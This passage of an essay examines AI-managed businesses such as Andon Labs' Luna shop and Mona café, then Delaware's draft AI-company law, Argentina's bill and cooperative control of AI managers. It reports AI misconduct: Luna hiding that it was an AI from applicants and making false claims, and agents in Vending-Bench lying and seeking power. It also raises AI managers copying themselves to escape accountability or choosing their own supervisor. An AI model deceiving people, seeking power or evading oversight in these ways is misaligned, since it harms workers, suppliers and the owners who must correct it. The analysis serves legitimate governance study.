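*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders, schedules and suppliers, most of them without human input. Luna reports broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs.

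Luna manages the shop, except for a few decisions reserved for people. These include large purchases and, as later became clear, dismissals, at least in practice. Andon Labs does not seem to have published a complete list, so a clerk who disagrees with Luna can't easily tell which decisions a person will review.

Legal responsibility is simpler, because Andon Labs employs the workers and guarantees their pay. They can claim their wages from the company however badly the shop does. Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which the company qualified with "for now". The landlord can also turn to Andon Labs, which signed the lease. The shop therefore doesn't test whether the law could recognise an AI manager. Andon Labs relies on humans in the loop to protect its own staff, although its Y Combinator profile calls safety from "humans in the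 loop" a mirage.

### Getting the doors open

Luna's best work was probably the launch. It designed the brand, chose the opening hours, commissioned a mural, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. People at Andon Labs had set up the accounts and the software, but Luna still had to do a lot of coordination to turn an empty unit into a staffed shop. According to Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs and so not a neutral judge, Luna also seemed to understand its finances better than the vending agents, which had kept buying as they approached bankruptcy.

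Luna offered some people jobs after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and it did not always mention that it was an AI unless they asked. It reasoned that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good applicants. A worker cooperative could not accept that reasoning, because its recruits are normally future co-owners and ought to know that an AI manages the firm.

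### Candles, tea and a lost rota

The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that a New York Times reporter who visited in April found four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the extra 999 on the shop floor. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, apparently because a menu listed countries alphabetically.

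The day after the grand opening, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask if someone could come in. A human manager might make the same mistake, but the clerks would probably have noticed that the rota was missing from the wall before the morning it was needed.

Luna also made false statements about the shop and about itself. It told one reporter that the shop sold tea, and it claimed to have signed the lease. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls this lying. At least some of the statements were probably mistakes, because at the launch Luna wrote with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but spoke with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, which is faster, cheaper and more easily confused. Either way, the owner has a problem, because a supplier who believes that Luna signs leases may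 also believe that it can commit the shop to other contracts.

Luna saw on camera that an employee was using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook, according to Claw Times, which cites NBC News. Petersson said this felt "dystopian". Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. It might similarly mistake a clerk looking up a product on her phone for one reading messages.

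In June two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess, an American hospital, tried to buy mugs. Customers have to order from Luna through a wired telephone, and Luna was offline. A clerk with ordinary authority could have sold them the mugs in a minute, but nobody had authorised this one to take money. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sent them payment links that failed. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

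### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026 under another AI manager, Mona. In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the kitchen had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) also quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

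Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor and notes that Mona has closed business deals. The sales figure doesn't show whether the café makes a profit, and Mona lost money on one event that it took on for publicity.

In both businesses the staff could often see at once that an order was wrong, but they had no right to stop it. They knew that the kitchen had no stove, and they could count the people who used the bathroom.

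### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), and Luna had kept forgiving the clerk.

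Luna had formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese summary of a report in The Decoder. On one shift the clerk was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved a purchase of snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the clerk bought them anyway.

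A staff member at Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the clerk was a good fit. Luna proposed a formal warning, but agreed to dismissal after the staff member told it that the clerk had already had warnings and prompted it further, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation.

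The people who control Luna suggested an answer when they asked it whether the employee was "really the right fit", and Luna gave that answer only at the second attempt. Andon Labs concedes that Luna "needed a nudge", so it was generous in calling this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee.

Petersson concluded that a human boss would have acted much sooner, which is surely true. The delay was also unfair to the clerk. Luna let 11 late arrivals pass without a note, so the clerk had some reason to think that nobody minded. Luna was then too quick to fill the vacancy, and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

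### Five months of losses

By mid-September the shop had about $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and its revenue was far below what it spent on running the AI model. These figures come from an SFGate reporter who visited the shop and is quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter was alone in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. When IEEE Spectrum interviewed a clerk about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

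The shop would have to do much better to support its staff. In spring it advertised 56 opening hours a week. If one clerk works at a time for $20 an hour, wages come to $1,120 a week. If half of each sale goes on buying the goods, the shop needs sales of $2,240 a week, or $40 for every hour it is open, to cover wages before paying rent or anything for Luna. Wages would have come to about $26,000 over 23 weeks. The $40,000 drop therefore looks too small to cover wages, rent, stock and AI, and Andon Labs may be paying some of the bills from another account.

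Andon Labs says it never expected a profit, and Barmann sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing the company. If he is right, the losses may be cheap advertising. A cooperative couldn't count on front-page coverage to make its mistakes worthwhile.

Reports conflict on how the staff feel about their jobs. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that Luna was a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, though he sometimes ignored its requests because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". The shop has had only about three employees at a time, which is too few to generalize from. The satisfied employees also have guaranteed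 pay and light supervision while somebody else covers the losses, and they would probably like that under a human manager too.

### Would a better model fix it?

Luna has changed models at least once. It launched on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both The Star and TechFeed say it was running on Claude Opus 4.8 by August. The Next Web still named Sonnet 4.6 that month, most likely because it repeated the launch details. Luna was therefore probably running on the weaker model when it made the mistakes of the first weeks, and on the stronger one at the time of the dismissal.

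Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other models. The most advanced reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. This suggests that better models will dismiss people more readily once somebody shows them the evidence. The test doesn't show whether they would have noticed the pattern without help, which Luna failed to do. Petersson worries about the opposite fault, because he thinks developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

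Stronger models have also done better in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business. According to Distill Intelligence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deception in a version where several agents compete, whereas the Opus models lied and sought power. This is partly encouraging for owners, since the more honest agent was also the better manager. But it also means that the choice of model affects how a firm treats its suppliers and rivals, so members would be unwise to leave that choice to whoever handles the software.

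Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and one of them might well choose better stock. The lost handbook is a different problem, because it depends partly on the software that stores an agent's notes and controls when the model receives them. A time clock and a spreadsheet could have flagged the third late arrival without AI.

Other businesses may soon provide better evidence. In September Andon Labs announced a research preview of Pion, the platform on which it runs its own AI-managed businesses, and opened a waiting list. Anyone admitted could hand a business to an agent with access to email, telephone and banking. A cooperative could apply, but it would have to guarantee its members' pay itself.

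### If the clerks owned the shop

If three clerks owned Andon Market as a worker cooperative and kept Luna as manager, two of Luna's decisions, ordering too many candles and dismissing the late clerk, would have quite different consequences.

Suppose Luna orders $3,000 worth of candles when the shop can sell only $1,000 worth. Andon Labs can currently cancel the order, but might not look at it unless it counts as a significant purchase. The clerk who unpacks the boxes can object only to Luna. If the order goes through, Andon Labs loses $2,000 and the clerks' pay stays the same.

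As owners, any two of the three could vote to overrule Luna the same afternoon. A rule letting any one member put an order on hold before it ships would work even better. If they missed the mistake, each would lose about $667, which would give them a stronger reason to read the order list than employees on guaranteed pay have. This incentive weakens as a cooperative grows. Among fifty members, the same mistake would cost each $40, and most would leave the checking to somebody else.

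The clerks would also bear all the other losses. A $40,000 drop in five months is more than $13,000 for each of three owners, and a shop that can't pay for its AI model can't pay their wages either. Limited liability would protect their homes but not their savings or their jobs. They would probably take the choice of stock away from Luna within weeks and leave it the deliveries, supplier emails and time off, which it seems to handle tolerably. Luna would then have a mandate rather than full management.

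The dismissal would change more, because at Andon Market only the company could reverse it. Petersson said Andon Labs would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical, but he did not think this one was. The clerk had no colleagues to appeal to and no reported grievance procedure.

In the cooperative, the clerk who was late would be one of the owners. Cooperatives usually require a vote to expel a member, so Luna could only recommend it. If the accused member could not vote, the other two would both have to agree to expel her. They might have to give a week or two's notice of the meeting, which is slow if somebody is leaving the shop unattended, so they would want the power to suspend her in the meantime. If they expelled her unfairly and had to pay her $2,000, each of them would lose $1,000, whereas today Andon Labs would pay the full amount for the same mistake.

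The two colleagues would probably have acted long before the seventeenth late arrival, because customers would have told them about the locked door and they would have borne the lost sales themselves. But friends can be reluctant to discipline each other, and in a group of three, one quarrel can end the business. An AI manager could help by keeping an accurate log and telling all three members when someone reached their agreed limit. If they had relied on Luna's log, they would have had to reconstruct 11 of the 17 late arrivals from memory.

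## Company law for AI managers: Delaware and Argentina

Andon Labs is responsible for what Luna does, because Luna cannot own anything or be sued. A draft law in Delaware would recognise an AI agent as the manager of a new kind of company, and a bill in Argentina would allow companies without shareholders. Neither is in force. A cooperative that wanted an AI manager would need to study both, because they would affect who may own such a company and who pays for its mistakes.

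### A company that nobody owns

In 2014 the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how a program might control a company under existing laws. A founder sets up a limited liability company, a form in which the owners' operating agreement can replace many of the statute's rules. The agreement commits the company to follow a program's decisions. The founder then puts in money and resigns, leaving the company with no owner. The program isn't a legal person, but the company is, so the program can use it to hold property and sign contracts.

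The resignation is the weak point, because company statutes usually close a company that has lost its last owner. A model law that several American states have adopted does so after 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, but other scholars doubt that a court would accept an agreement so far from what legislators intended.

People close to the Delaware plan have also given different accounts of existing law. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a 2023 essay in which John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. According to Government Technology, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, had told the state's AI commission that an agent probably could not start a limited liability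 company there because the rules contain various "human touches". Both may be right, since operating a company is different from founding one and laws vary by state.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed in 2018 that Bayern's method could work but argued that it was dangerous. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to be most successful in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. A company would also give the software a respectable identity and hide that no person controlled it. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another. LoPucki doubted that any one government could enforce a ban, because states compete for registration fees.

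This objection applies more to secret companies that move around than to one that is open about having an AI manager. But for anyone interested in collective ownership, a simpler defect of the memberless company is that nobody has a right to its surplus or the final say over it.

### One owner and an AI manager

In June 2025, Delaware's legislature ordered work on a trial scheme for AI agents through Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), which the governor signed that July. The committee that did the work produced a 36-page draft dated 2 June, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

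An AIC has exactly one owner, called the "member" in the draft, and dissolves if it loses that owner, which rules out Bayern's method. One AIC may not own another, but on a literal reading, an AIC could own an ordinary Delaware company that owns a second AIC. If the second AIC owned the first, also through an ordinary company, no person would own either of them. The committee in charge of the trial could refuse such an arrangement, but a permanent law would need a rule against it.

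The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager must document each action in a signed record. If the company loses its AI manager, the owner must run the business and appoint another within 30 days.

The owner also names a person as its representative. The company's registered agent, which receives legal papers for the company, must keep that person's contact details. Creditors can contact the representative, who acts for the owner but does not guarantee the AIC's debts.

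The AI manager is the company's legal agent, so contracts it signs within the company's stated purpose should normally bind the company. This purpose appears in a public certificate, and the draft treats outsiders as knowing its contents. A miller who sold ten tonnes of flour to an AIC set up to write software might therefore struggle to enforce the sale.

The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, describes a stricter rule, under which a contract binds the company only if the agent's compliance system can prove that the agent had authority. The June draft contains no such condition. This benefits suppliers, who might otherwise lose a sale because of a fault in the agent's compliance log.

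It is less clear how many decisions the owner can keep. The AI manager must follow the operating agreement, so the agreement can presumably forbid it to borrow more than $50,000. But the agreement cannot change the section that gives management to the AI, so an owner that reserved every decision about prices, orders and shifts for itself might break the statute. The safer course is probably to limit what the AI may do and, where possible, build the same limits into the software. The draft lets the owner change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training" without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them stays correct.

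Under the draft, only the owner may start a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights. The AI manager could prepare a case against a supplier, but the owner would have to bring it. The plan's supporters seem to have overlooked this exception to the AI's authority. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits.

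### What an AI manager is presumed to know

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, and they are awkward to apply when only software handled the relevant information. Under the draft, the AI agent and the company are presumed to know any fact the agent possesses or retains. The agent is also presumed to have intended its own actions and whatever consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

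Suppose an AIC supplies bread to schools, and a mill emails to recall a batch of flour. The AI manager omits the recall when it summarises its messages, and sends the bread. The company could not easily defend itself by arguing that no human had seen the email. If a school had to prove what the company knew, the presumption would start in the school's favour.

The presumption also covers facts the agent "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. A large language model may have learned from a good part of the public library, whose contents a human manager would not be presumed to know. A better model can work out more facts, so its company would be presumed to know more. This gives owners some reason to choose a weaker model, which the drafters can't have wanted. Courts normally let a party rebut a presumption, but the draft gives no guidance on how a company could show that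 its AI manager had failed to make a connection.

The draft applies these rules to the AI agent and the company, but does not automatically extend them to the owner. The owner could still find it hard to claim ignorance, because it has a right to see all the company's records.

### Assets, debts and cash

A founder can often start an ordinary limited liability company with very little money, but an AIC must always be "adequately capitalized". It has to be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does and pay its debts as they fall due. It must also pass two numerical tests based on a minimum amount, which the draft does not specify and the Secretary of State would set.

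If the minimum were $200,000, a company with assets of $900,000, debts of $650,000 and $150,000 in cash would get these results:

| Test | The company needs | It has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | More than $850,000, which is its debts plus the minimum | $900,000 | Pass |
| Cash | At least $200,000 in cash or similar holdings | $150,000 | Fail |

The company could fix this by selling $50,000 worth of flour at cost, which would raise cash without changing its total assets. Otherwise the owner would have to pay in $50,000. Uncertain debts also count. If a customer brought a claim that the accountants valued at $60,000, the company would need more than $910,000 in assets and would fail the asset test too.

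An adequately capitalized company protects its owner from claims that the company was merely the owner's instrument, or that the owner is liable for it under the law of agency. That protection depends on the company's finances at the time of the disputed act. An AI manager could take the company below the cash minimum with one large order and restore the balance within days, so a court might need to know what the balance was on the day of the act.

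An owner who fails a test does not become liable for everything, because another clause in the draft still prevents creditors from pursuing an owner merely for being the owner. A creditor of an underfunded AIC would have to prove one of the arguments that the lost protection had blocked. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the shield more simply, as ending where the owner fails to capitalize the company.

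However, a creditor may have an easier way to get paid, because the owner must keep adding capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors may enforce that duty on the company's behalf. If a bad contract cut the company's assets from $900,000 to $600,000, the owner would have to put in more than $250,000, whereas the owner of an ordinary company could usually refuse to add money.

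Read literally, this duty would nearly cancel the liability shield. If an AIC caused $5 million of damage that it couldn't pay for, it would also be more than $5 million short of adequate capital, and the injured party could try to make the owner pay the shortfall. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that, because Zeberkiewicz described the shield as a company's reason to take part. A court might read the duty more narrowly, or legislators might rewrite it.

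Critics have mostly worried that the shield is too generous. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) cites the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker, who told the Financial Times that it looked excessive and that its justification was underdeveloped. His case is good only if the duty to add capital turns out to be weaker than it appears, because a minimum of $200,000 would not cover much of the cost of a serious injury.

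The owner of an AIC can be liable even if the company is properly funded. The owner is liable if it used the company for fraud or for a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include violations the owner should have known about. The owner is also liable if it knew or should have known that the company was doing business outside its stated purpose and allowed this to continue. A fraud that the AI manager devised by itself would normally remain the company's liability. But the owner could still be liable under other law for its own conduct, such as keeping an AI manager in place after repeated warnings that it was cheating customers.

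### A trial with an off switch

At first, AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state supervises companies and may exempt them from some of its rules. The trial would last 30 months, and no company could test its idea for more than 24 months. A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and choose two of its other members. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice would also sit on it. The draft reserves no seat for workers or consumers.

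Under the draft, an applicant lists the Delaware rules it wants waived, and the agency that enforces each rule can veto the exemption. Neither Allan Kyle, a member of the state's AI commission, nor Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, could tell Spotlight Delaware which rules companies might want waived. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply, but the draft does not expressly protect the state's employment rules, so a union would want to read every application.

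The applicant must also swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its AI agent, and describe the emergency measures it would use to stop unauthorised activity. Officials may suspend a company immediately if they have reasonable grounds to think it is breaking the law or going beyond its purpose. The committee's decisions cannot be appealed to a court under the usual administrative rules.

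For a firm that rents its model from a large supplier, terminating the agent would mean cancelling its passwords, bank access and account with the supplier. The model would keep running for other customers. The draft requires a description and an oath but no demonstration. A committee would learn much more if it asked to see the agent switched off and had someone check that it could no longer place an order.

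Before an AIC deals with anyone, it must name its owner, disclose the liability shield and the date the test ends, explain how to complain, and say that Delaware doesn't endorse it. These warnings are useful to a supplier considering a five-year contract, because the company may close in two years.

The draft's definitions seem to stop an AIC from trading with individuals, a large restriction that the public discussion has missed. A company may test its idea only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. An AIC could therefore sell bread to a café but not to a passer-by. Andon Market couldn't operate in the trial, and neither could a drivers' cooperative that carries ordinary passengers. This may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also preserves consumer-protection law and lets people complain to the Attorney General.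 If it is deliberate, it is a sensible precaution for a first trial.

### Could a cooperative own one?

The draft never mentions cooperatives, unions or guilds, and no official seems to have explained how it would treat them. The answers below are an interpretation of the June text, which permits ownership by individuals and by Delaware corporations, limited partnerships, statutory trusts and limited liability companies. Only entities organised in Delaware may apply for the trial, so describing the owner as "a person or an entity" is accurate for the company form but not for the trial.

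| Who wants to own the AIC | Could they do so in the trial? |
|---|---|
| Eight bakers in their own names | No, because an AIC has one owner and individuals can't apply |
| A cooperative that is legally a Delaware corporation | Probably |
| A cooperative from Colorado or New York | Only through a Delaware company that it owns |
| An unincorporated union | Only through a Delaware company that it or its members set up |
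| A DAO that has never registered | Only through a Delaware company, and somebody would have to sign for it |

A collective would thus have two tiers, a structure that Karsten Brensing has proposed for AI-run companies. In a cooperative's version, the members would belong to the upper tier, where they would vote, elect a board and share the surplus. The AI manager would run the lower tier, the AIC. Its profits would go to the cooperative, which would divide them under its own bylaws. The bakery could keep one vote per member under the draft.

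The arrangement also limits what members can lose. If the AIC failed and its creditors enforced the duty to add capital, they could take the cooperative's bank balance and perhaps its oven. They normally couldn't take the bakers' homes, because the cooperative is itself a corporation with limited liability. This would be a real improvement for members of an unregistered DAO, who may be personally liable for the group's debts, although they could get most of the same protection by registering an ordinary company.

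The money is a bigger obstacle. The $200,000 minimum is twice the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna to start the whole shop. It comes to $4,000 each for fifty members, or $25,000 each for eight bakers. Applicants must also prove that they are adequately capitalized themselves. If the committee applied the same test to the cooperative, the bakers might have to raise twice as much, and all of it would have to stay in cash or near-cash.

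The AI manager's power over the members also depends on who employs them. If the bakers became employees of the AIC, the AI manager would be their boss, and each baker would have one vote in the organisation that owned their employer. If they stayed employees of the cooperative, the AIC could buy flour and sell bread to cafés but would have no power to discipline the bakers. The second design gives up some of the savings from AI management, but it needs no special clause to stop the AI manager from dismissing members.

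Two tiers also create a bottleneck, because the fifty members would communicate officially with the AIC through one representative, who could forget, delay or reinterpret what they had voted for. They would need bylaws that state the representative's powers and let them replace him quickly. Only the cooperative has the statutory right to inspect the AIC's records, so the bylaws should pass that right on to each member. A member who was refused could not get the company's reports from the state, because under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not apply to records that officials collect in the trial.

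### Can AI owe a manager's duties?

Company managers normally owe two fiduciary duties. The duty of loyalty forbids them to enrich themselves or their friends at the company's expense. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and take decisions seriously. The legal scholar Robert Rhee has asked whether AI can owe such duties at all.

A court could probably assess an AI manager's care much as it would a person's, for example by asking whether a sensible café manager would have bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as Mona did. Penalizing carelessness would be harder. A human manager can pay damages, lose her job and have trouble finding another, but an AI manager has no savings, and a ban on it would have to specify whether the next version of the same model was included.

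Loyalty is a stranger problem because an AI manager has no relatives whose businesses it might favour, but the company that supplies its model may also sell cloud storage or payment services, or take money from advertisers. If the model steered the bakery towards those services, the bakery would suffer from disloyalty although the AI manager gained nothing. The bakery would want to hold the supplier responsible, but under ordinary law a software supplier is usually a contractor that owes only what its contract says, and its standard terms are unlikely to promise loyalty.

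The Delaware draft does not answer Rhee's question. It requires the AI manager to obey the statute and the operating agreement, but places the duties of loyalty and care on the owner, who owes them to the company. In most companies, the manager owes these duties and the owner benefits from them. Delaware already lets limited liability companies remove their managers' fiduciary duties by contract, so the change is less radical than it looks. Its main use is probably to protect creditors, who would bear the loss if an owner took all the money out of a failing company. In a healthy company, that loss would fall mostly on the owner.

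Enforcement is doubtful, though. Because only the owner may sue in the company's name, an owner that betrayed its AIC would have to sue itself. A court could appoint a receiver to wind up the company, and the receiver might be able to bring the claim, but the draft doesn't specify this.

A cooperative that owned the AIC would have a board, and directors of a Delaware corporation must be human beings. They would owe fiduciary duties to the cooperative, including some duty to supervise its largest asset. Suppose the bakery's directors never opened the AI manager's reports and the bakery lost $300,000. The members could sue on the cooperative's behalf, but Delaware courts generally require proof of bad faith rather than inattention. The bylaws could strengthen supervision by requiring one director to read the reports each week and tell the members about any order above a certain size. Rhee's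 question would then matter less to the bakers, because the duties would still fall on people who can be sued and voted out.

### Which AI did it?

A miller who receives an emailed order from a bakery's "purchasing agent" may not know what sent it. The sender could be one model or several sharing the work, or fifty copies today and a different model tomorrow. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach argues that existing law cannot deal with AI agents unless there are ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish who authorised it. Where money or serious risk is involved, there must also be funds to pay.

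A registered company solves most of the miller's problem. An AIC must include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name and disclose its owner's details and registration number. The miller can sue the company without knowing which copy of the AI wrote the email. If the owner replaces the model, as Andon Labs did with Luna's, the company still owes its old debts. The signed records should help show what the AI manager did, if they are more complete than Luna's log of late arrivals.

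The AI agent itself is much harder to identify, which makes it harder to keep a bad manager from managing again. A disqualified company director can be identified by name and date of birth, but an AI manager that cheated suppliers at one AIC could reappear at another under a new name. The draft requires a summary of the agent's structure and training, but only in the operating agreement, which does not have to be public.

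*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that such companies could hold corporate rights while avoiding accountability by cloning themselves. This is dangerous partly because existing legal remedies work poorly against copying. If the owner of an indebted bakery gives the oven to a friend, the creditors can ask a court to bring it back. If an AI manager copies the bakery's recipes, supplier contacts and working notes to a new company, the old company still has all of them. Customers can then move to the new company, leaving the creditors with a business that still has all its assets on paper but no income.

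An AI manager could not do this alone inside the trial, because only a prospective owner may form an AIC, and each new idea needs its own application. A dishonest owner could still try it through an ordinary company outside the trial. A register of AI agents might help, but its rules would have to define how much an agent's software may change before it counts as a different agent. For now, requiring owners to disclose every company that the same AI system manages for them is probably more useful.

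### Who wants the law, and where it stands

Supporters argue mainly that AI agents are already doing business and that the law should give their customers somebody to sue. Callahan told the committee in June that technology companies would operate regardless, and that the lack of accountability was a problem for the ordinary people dealing with them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that if the United States gives AI-run companies no supervised way to operate, they will move offshore and use anonymous systems that no court can reach.

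This is a fair argument for making somebody answer for AI agents, but it doesn't explain why the owner needs a new shield. A business that uses an AI agent, such as Andon Labs, can already be sued under its own name. The most anonymous operators are the least likely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The best case for the trial is that it would produce evidence, although the state would keep much of it confidential. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

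Delaware also has a financial interest. More than two million companies pay it over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 20,000 of them would raise $20 million, about 1% of what Delaware already collects from companies. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" to an April post in which the billionaire Mark Cuban said a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency.

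Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to use AICs. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the official who would run the trial presented the plan with the founder of the firm building it. Norm Ai may well know more than most about supervising AI agents, but it could also sell that supervision to the companies that enter the trial. The committee should therefore publish any commercial interest its advisers have in the rules. Spotlight Delaware reported in June that it was unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the proposal.

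On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Comer referred to potential harm and a lack of transparency. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter, and no reply seems to be public.

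The bill was still a draft on 19 November and nobody had introduced it, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). State Representative Cyndie Romer expects the legislature to take it up in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. The scheme could then take up to six months to start. If the legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it in June 2027, a cooperative might have to wait until December to apply.

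### Argentina's optional shareholders

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed something that sounds closer to Bayern's ownerless company. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, he called in a Financial Times opinion article for a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with no need for a human shareholder, owner or director. Argentina's more cautious bill makes shareholders optional but keeps a human representative, and it gives unlimited liability to the promoter, the person who sets up the company. There is no sign that the bill has become law.

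Delaware would require the company to hold money to protect creditors, whereas Argentina would let them pursue a person. If an AI-run company in Argentina left $500,000 unpaid, the promoter could lose her house. In principle, this protects creditors more than Delaware's rule does, but they can recover from the promoter only what she owns. A minimum amount of cash is also harder to fake, because someone who planned to cheat suppliers under Argentina's rule could pay a person with no assets to sign the forms, as fraudsters already do with ordinary companies.

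Unlimited liability is also a poor fit for a cooperative. If one of the eight bakers signed as promoter, she alone would risk her home for a business that benefited all of them. Even if the other seven promised to share any loss, creditors could collect the full debt from her first, as they could from a partner in an unregistered DAO. A cooperative with its own legal identity would be a better promoter, if the final law allows it to act as one.

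Since shareholders are optional, a cooperative might hold all the shares and get much the same two tiers as in Delaware. Without shareholders, the surplus would stay in a company that nobody owned. The human representative would then be the main check on the AI manager, and the most important clause in the law would be the one that determines who can replace the representative. If the company could do so, the AI manager might choose its own supervisor.

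## Whether owners can still control an AI manager

A cooperative has members who can vote to stop an AI manager from choosing its own supervisor, unlike an Argentine company without shareholders. But people can own an organisation, and even vote in it, and still lose practical control of it. This happened to shareholders and union members long before AI, and some researchers now expect it to happen to people in general.

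### Shareholders without control

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance and judged that managers controlled 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth. No shareholder in these companies had a large enough stake to challenge the managers. Most shareholders signed a form that let someone chosen by the managers vote for them, so the managers could in effect appoint their own successors. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control. Later critics thought they had overcounted the companies controlled by managers, because some families kept control through stakes that were hard to trace.

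One member, one vote only partly weakens this argument. Members of a worker cooperative work in the business, so they can see late deliveries and empty shelves. They can't sell their shares on an exchange when they are unhappy, which gives them more reason to complain. In a large cooperative, though, a member has about as little reason to read the manager's reports as a small shareholder.

Equal votes also remove one check on bad managers. An investor can buy up the shares of a badly run company and replace its management. Nobody can buy a majority of a cooperative's votes, so its members have to organise a manager's dismissal themselves.

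### Leaders whom members keep re-electing

The sociologist Robert Michels studied organisations that were supposed to be democratic, above all the German Social Democratic Party and its allied unions. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that a large membership cannot decide everything and so needs full-time officials. The officials learn the law and the accounts and run the party newspaper. Most members are grateful or bored, and keep re-electing them. In time, the officials care more about keeping their posts and preserving the organisation than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

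One member, one vote does little to answer Michels, because the members he studied could already vote their leaders out. An AI manager would strengthen some of the causes of oligarchy he identified, since it could know the accounts better than any treasurer and might also write the members' newsletter. It would have no salary to protect and no fear of returning to the factory floor, but the people around it may have both concerns. A general manager who writes its instructions could stay in office for years by being the only person who understands it. Officers can also entrench themselves without an AI, as they did at the New York drivers' cooperative when they extended their own terms.

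Michels's law has at least one well-documented exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office for decades and sitting officers often lost. Printers worked unusual hours and spent much of their free time together, so they did not depend on officers for union news. A cooperative with an AI manager could encourage something similar by giving opposition candidates the membership list and a way to reach every member without going through the AI manager.

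### Votes without leverage

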